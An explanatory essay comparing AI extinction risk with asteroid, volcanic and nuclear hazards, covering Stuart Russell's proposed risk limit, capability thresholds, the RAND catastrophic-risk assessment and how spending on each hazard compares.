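Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI even though nobody can check a probability of extinction as small as one in a million. A comparison hazard can supply a limit for the risk. A regulator can then ask whether anyone has shown that the risk from AI is below that limit, even if people disagree about how large the risk is.

### Russell's standard

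Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the best-known textbook on AI, proposed such a limit on 2 December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him saying that AI risk should be comparable to or lower than "the background risk that we face from asteroids and so on". He thought people would accept a risk close to 1 in 100 million per year. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that the judge told lawyers Russell couldn't discuss extinction at the trial.

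Over a century, his limit comes to 1 − (1 − 0.00000001)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,000,000, which is Ord's figure for asteroids and comets. But the limit could change a great deal depending on what "and so on" includes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites Ord's total for all natural hazards, which is about 1 in 10,000 per century. A limit based on that total would permit a hundred times as much risk, almost entirely because the total includes supervolcanoes.

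*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) quotes Russell deriving a similar limit from nuclear power. Russell reasons that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That is correct if the risk of extinction from AI is 10% per century. If it is 10% per decade, they are a million to ten million times too dangerous.

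Russell's meltdown figure is strict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites British nuclear limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 per plant per year. The last row of the table uses the looser limit, made ten times stricter for extinction, which is the smallest step Russell allows.

| Basis of the limit | Per year | Per century | How far a 1% risk per century exceeds it |
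|---|---|---|---|
| "Asteroid test" discussed for colliders | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 100,000 times |
| Russell's testimony | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 times |
| Ord's total natural risk | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| Looser British nuclear limit, made ten times stricter | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |

The limits differ by a factor of 10,000, but someone who thinks the risk from AI this century is somewhere between 0.2% and 50% would find that it exceeds all of them. A standard can therefore be useful even when the probability is unknown. Russell said he didn't know where the widely quoted estimates came from. The choice of limit matters only for people with low estimates. For example, a risk of 1 in 20,000 per century would exceed the first two limits but not the others.

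It also matters whether the limit is set per year or per century. McAleese uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as asteroids, which build up for as long as people are exposed, and step risks, which come all at once with an event such as the creation of superhuman AI. If nearly all the danger from AI fell within five years, Russell's annual limit would permit a total risk of 1 in 20 million. The equivalent limit per century would permit twenty times that risk in the same five years.

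### Proving that a system meets the limit

Russell argued in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to the US Senate that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators. In an interview in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies must prove their systems are safe and benefit people, but admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane.

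Even with a definition, a developer can't prove from experience that the risk is low enough. By the 3/*T* rule, showing that the annual risk is below 1 in 100 million would take 300 million years of survival. The developer therefore has to rely on an argument, which could be wrong. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. The possible flaw alone then adds a risk of 1 in a million, which is as much as Russell's limit allows over a century.

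Weak systems can pass easily. A spam filter, for example, has no means of killing anyone, so nobody needs 300 million years of data to show that it is safe. Passing gets harder as systems gain abilities that could matter in a disaster. A developer might satisfy a regulator for years by showing that its systems lack those abilities, then be unable to show this for its next model.

### Nuclear limits and AI thresholds

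*Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper on the legal responsibility of AI companies, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI, though it accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. Nuclear safety limits cap how often an accident may happen. An operator can estimate that frequency with fault trees and check it roughly against the accident record. Counting Chernobyl, five cores have melted in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is 2,500 times the rate Russell called acceptable, if he meant it per reactor.

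AI companies instead mostly define thresholds by the abilities that would trigger extra precautions. They published frameworks naming these abilities after 16 developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes these thresholds as largely qualitative. For example, "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon identifies a real concern but doesn't specify how much help is too much. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), depends on how far a system would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Read literally, that could excuse two companies whose systems would each enable the same attack, because neither system would enable it uniquely.

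One big advantage of capability thresholds is that people can test them now. Researchers can give volunteers a task with and without an AI system and compare the results. But when a system crosses the threshold, a regulator learns only that harm has become possible, and someone still has to decide what probability of harm is tolerable.

When *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) appeared, no major jurisdiction had publicly decided how much risk to accept from high-risk AI. The paper calls for a public process like the one behind aviation's limit of one in a billion, and notes that there is often no record of AI accidents from which to derive a number. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the example of medical devices, for which the US regulator considers the chance of a malfunction, the chance that it harms a patient and the number of patients exposed.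 It also suggests using subjective probabilities where experts disagree. According to NDTV, Russell wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

The delay has a downside. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without an accepted tolerance for AI risk, companies can use the language of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can verify.

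Whoever sets a limit must also decide whether it applies to each developer or to all of them together. Nuclear limits apply to each plant, so the total risk rises with the number of plants. If ten AI companies were each allowed an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year and used all of it, the total risk would be about 1 in 10 million per year. An extinction limit therefore needs to cover all developers together, and someone has to divide it among them.

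### Chosen risks, benefits and side effects

For most people, the risk from AI is as involuntary as the risk from asteroids, because a few companies choose to build advanced AI and everyone else would share the consequences. Russell asked in the Whitworth interview who gave developers the right to risk human extinction "without asking us". Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of acceptable risk, estimated in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones. This could justify a looser limit for AI than for asteroids if the danger fell mainly on the people who chose it, as it does in rock climbing.

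*Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's view that chief executives can't stop racing on their own. One of them told Russell that any who tried would be replaced. Governments could stop them all at once, so the risk is still avoidable. That supports a stricter limit, as Kent argued about colliders. In Russell's favour, a new risk the size of Ord's asteroid risk would raise total natural risk by only 1%.

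AI could also do a lot of good, which asteroids can't. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, or 100 million over a century. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. By this arithmetic, the risk is worth taking, and Russell's limit is thousands of times too strict.

The arithmetic leaves out everyone who would have been born later. It also assumes that people must accept the 1% risk now or lose the benefits for good. If ten more years of safety work would cut the risk to 0.1%, the delay in medicine would lead to 10 million deaths, but the lower risk would prevent 72 million in expectation. Less dangerous AI systems might provide some of the medicine in the meantime.

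A friendly superhuman AI might also protect us from other hazards, for example by deflecting asteroids or finding a way to survive a super-eruption. McAleese estimates, very roughly, that each year of delay would lower AI risk by one percentage point by giving researchers more time. That year would also expose humanity to a risk of about 0.0001% from natural hazards. On those figures, natural hazards give almost no reason to hurry. If AI carried a 10% risk and then permanently removed every natural hazard, the protection would take about 100,000 years to offset that risk.

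Human-made dangers give a better reason to hurry AI development than natural ones do. Suppose that engineered diseases, nuclear war and other non-AI threats carry a combined risk of 3% per century, or about 0.03% per year, and that AI would end them. A one-year delay would still reduce total risk if it lowered AI risk by McAleese's figure of one percentage point, but not if that figure is a hundred times too high.

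A strict limit on AI could raise other risks, just as a country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. If only the most careful developers obeyed the limit, less careful ones might develop advanced AI first. This is a serious objection to a limit in one country, but a much weaker one to a treaty that binds all the leading developers. Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute that Gowers advises, expects that a treaty slowing AI development would do far more for safety in the short term than mathematical research would.

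### Risk with and without prevention

Asteroid risk has a natural baseline, which is the chance of extinction if nobody tries to deflect an asteroid. If that chance is 1 in 1,000,000 and deflection would work half the time, the remaining risk is 1 in 2,000,000. Both numbers are meaningful, and the first does not depend on whether humans can detect asteroids.

AI has no such starting point, because without human action there would be no AI. Nor can safety work simply be subtracted from a developer's plans, because some of it is ordinary product development. A system that ignores instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. An estimate of AI risk therefore has to include a forecast of what companies and governments will do. McAleese points out that Ord's 10% estimate already assumes serious efforts to reduce the risk. McAleese's own guess was 50% for superhuman AI created in 2022,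 when little of this work existed.

This can reverse a ranking. The figures for AI in the next table are invented.

| Hazard | Chance of extinction without prevention | With prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5,000,000 |

AI ranks first in the column for risk without precautions and last in the column for remaining risk. A minister who saw only the remaining risk might cancel the AI precautions because AI looked like the smaller risk, and so raise that risk to 1 in 10. Remaining risk measures the danger people still face, but anyone deciding whether to keep a precaution needs to know what would happen without it.

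### How RAND compared hazards with unequal evidence

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks. RAND, a research organisation, examined AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, gave frequencies where the natural record allowed it: a super-eruption about every 15,000 years, and an impact by an object about 3 km across about every 10 million years. For nuclear war this century, they found estimates from negligible to over 80%. They gave no figure for AI, whose likelihood they called "deeply uncertain" and dependent on human decisions. (Anu Narayanan of RAND is not the Arvind Narayanan who wrote with Kapoor.)

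They didn't rank the hazards by probability, partly because they would have had little confidence in any estimate for the newest and least understood risks, even one from a careful survey of experts. The six hazards also work so differently that, in their view, a probability ranking "would submerge more information than it would reveal". For example, their figures put super-eruptions at about 670 times the frequency of 3 km impacts, but it doesn't follow that super-eruptions are 670 times as likely to wipe people out.

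They instead asked the same questions about each hazard: how it would unfold, what it would do, how good the evidence is and what people could do about it. Their answers to the last question are useful even without probabilities. They found no credible way to prevent a super-eruption, so effort must go into warnings, evacuation and recovery. For AI, they listed ways to prevent harm, such as pausing development until safety protocols exist, but marked recovery as "not applicable" because the possible disasters are so unclear. A government that relied on recovering afterwards would therefore be much worse off with AI than with a volcano.

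Willis and colleagues also consider net risk, the risk that remains after counting a hazard's benefits and any precautions. Net risk matters for AI but hardly at all for asteroids or volcanoes, which offer society no benefits.

Leaving out the probabilities avoids false precision, but an agency still has to divide its budget. If it gives AI nothing, it has in effect judged the risk to be small or the available measures useless. The RAND report recommends developing plans for a risk when the evidence is adequate, which could favour well-measured hazards over larger ones. But it also warns against looking for solutions only where evidence is easy to find, stresses that low confidence doesn't mean low probability, and recommends research and more flexible planning where uncertainty will remain.

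### What planetary-defence spending implies

Governments pay for asteroid surveys and deflection tests even though no large asteroid has struck in recorded history. NASA's DART test alone cost about $325 million. According to the World Economic Forum, Russell compares regulating AI to building a planetary defence system before a disaster.

This precedent does answer one argument against acting on AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recounts that when California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, several members of Congress and the state's governor objected that it addressed harms nobody had observed. Nobody has observed an asteroid wiping out a city either, yet few people think planetary defence should wait until one does. Astronomers do have evidence from craters and orbits, though, so the precedent supports acting before a disaster only when there is other evidence of the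 danger.

The comparison doesn't show how much to spend on AI risk. Most of the benefit of planetary defence comes from protection against smaller asteroids, which hit far more often and could each devastate a region. The planetary defence budget therefore doesn't measure what governments would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and it would be a mistake to multiply that budget by the ratio of AI risk to asteroid risk.

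The choice depends on how much risk the money removes. Suppose $1 billion could remove either all of the asteroid risk Ord estimates or a thousandth of AI risk.

| AI extinction risk per century | Expected lives saved by spending on AI | Expected lives saved by spending on asteroids |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 800 | 8,000 |

AI is a far greater risk than asteroids in every row, but in the last row the money does more good if it is spent on asteroids. The "thousandth" is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Astronomers can calculate how many undiscovered asteroids a new telescope should find, while AI safety researchers can't yet say how much extinction risk another billion dollars would remove. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI the largest share of new money, but they based that on judgement rather than a calculation like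 this one.

### Checking one claim from start to finish

It takes five steps to properly check the claim that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction.

**Outcome.** Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that people discuss the probability before saying what the danger is. He breaks risk into the hazard, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. For asteroids, these are an impact, the world's population and the share of people an impact would kill. "AI" is too vague to be the hazard, so here the hazard is any AI system that kills people on its own initiative or because someone misuses it. For both asteroids and AI, extinction means a population below 5,000, so a permanent dictatorship run by AI would not count, however bad it was.

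The claim that AI is less likely than asteroids to cause human extinction needs a time limit, so this comparison covers the next hundred years. A shorter period would favor the claim, since superforecasters in 2022 thought AI was less likely than natural hazards to cause extinction by 2030. But those hazards included supervolcanoes, so the forecasts don't show that AI ranked below asteroids alone. The same forecasters also badly underestimated AI progress.

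Based on Ord's figure for the chance of a large impact, asteroid risk is at most about 1 in 60,000, and his own estimate of the risk is 1 in 1,000,000. The claim is true only if AI risk is lower than the asteroid figure, whichever of these is right.

AI risk has no measured rate, but we can work out what has to be true for it to be below 1 in 1,000,000 this century. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superhuman AI arrives in that time. The chance of then losing control of it and going extinct has to be below 1 in 800,000. That could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control, followed by a 1 in 800 chance that this kills everyone. Anyone who claims the risk is this low needs good reasons for both numbers, and has to fit the risk from misuse under the same 1 in 1,000,000 limit. They also have to allow for a mistake in their argument. If there is a 10% chance that it is mistaken, and the risk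 in that case is 1 in 1,000, this adds 1 in 10,000 to the total, which is 100 times the limit.

People's estimates can depend on how they are asked. The same group of college graduates put extinction by AI at 2% in one survey and 1 in 30 million in another. The first answer contradicts the claim, and the second appears to support it. The fair test is to ask the same people about both hazards in the same way. The 2022 tournament came close to doing this. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 88 times their median for all non-anthropogenic causes, and the AI experts' median was 750 times the experts' median for those causes. The speaker should also give a number for each hazard before hearing anyone else's.

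Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports that, at a panel in June 2026, Ezra Karger said forecasters should start from questions policymakers care about. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, wanted forecasts to inform decisions while people remained responsible for them. The evidence needed to support the claim depends on the decision it is used for. A company that used it to get a system approved would be saying that the system meets Russell's limit, and would need to prove that. A minister who used it to justify cutting AI safety work would need an estimate of the risk after the cut. Someone dividing a budget would also need to know what the money could achieve.

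The claim therefore cannot be treated as an established fact about this century. Nobody has shown it to be false, but the forecasts that directly compare the hazards contradict it, and accepting it requires far more confidence about AI than anyone has justified.

That conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate of AI risk. The next table uses a risk of 1% per century, then one a hundred times smaller.

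| Conclusion | If AI risk is 1% | If AI risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely than an asteroid or comet to cause extinction | Yes | Yes |
| AI exceeds Russell's limit | Yes, 10,000 times over | Yes, 100 times over |
| AI exceeds Ord's total natural risk | Yes, 100 times over | No, it equals it |
| AI is a greater risk than nuclear war, at Ord's 1 in 1,000 | Yes | No |
| $1 billion does more good on AI than on asteroids, in the example above | Yes | No |

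The first two conclusions still hold, while the others depend on the estimate. A sceptic's ranking is more sensitive to error. Someone who puts AI risk at 1 in 2 million per century can rank it below Ord's asteroid risk, but if that estimate is a hundred times too low, the true risk is 1 in 20,000, three times the ceiling for asteroids and comets. The ranking would withstand an error of that size only if the sceptic's estimate were below 1 in 100 million.
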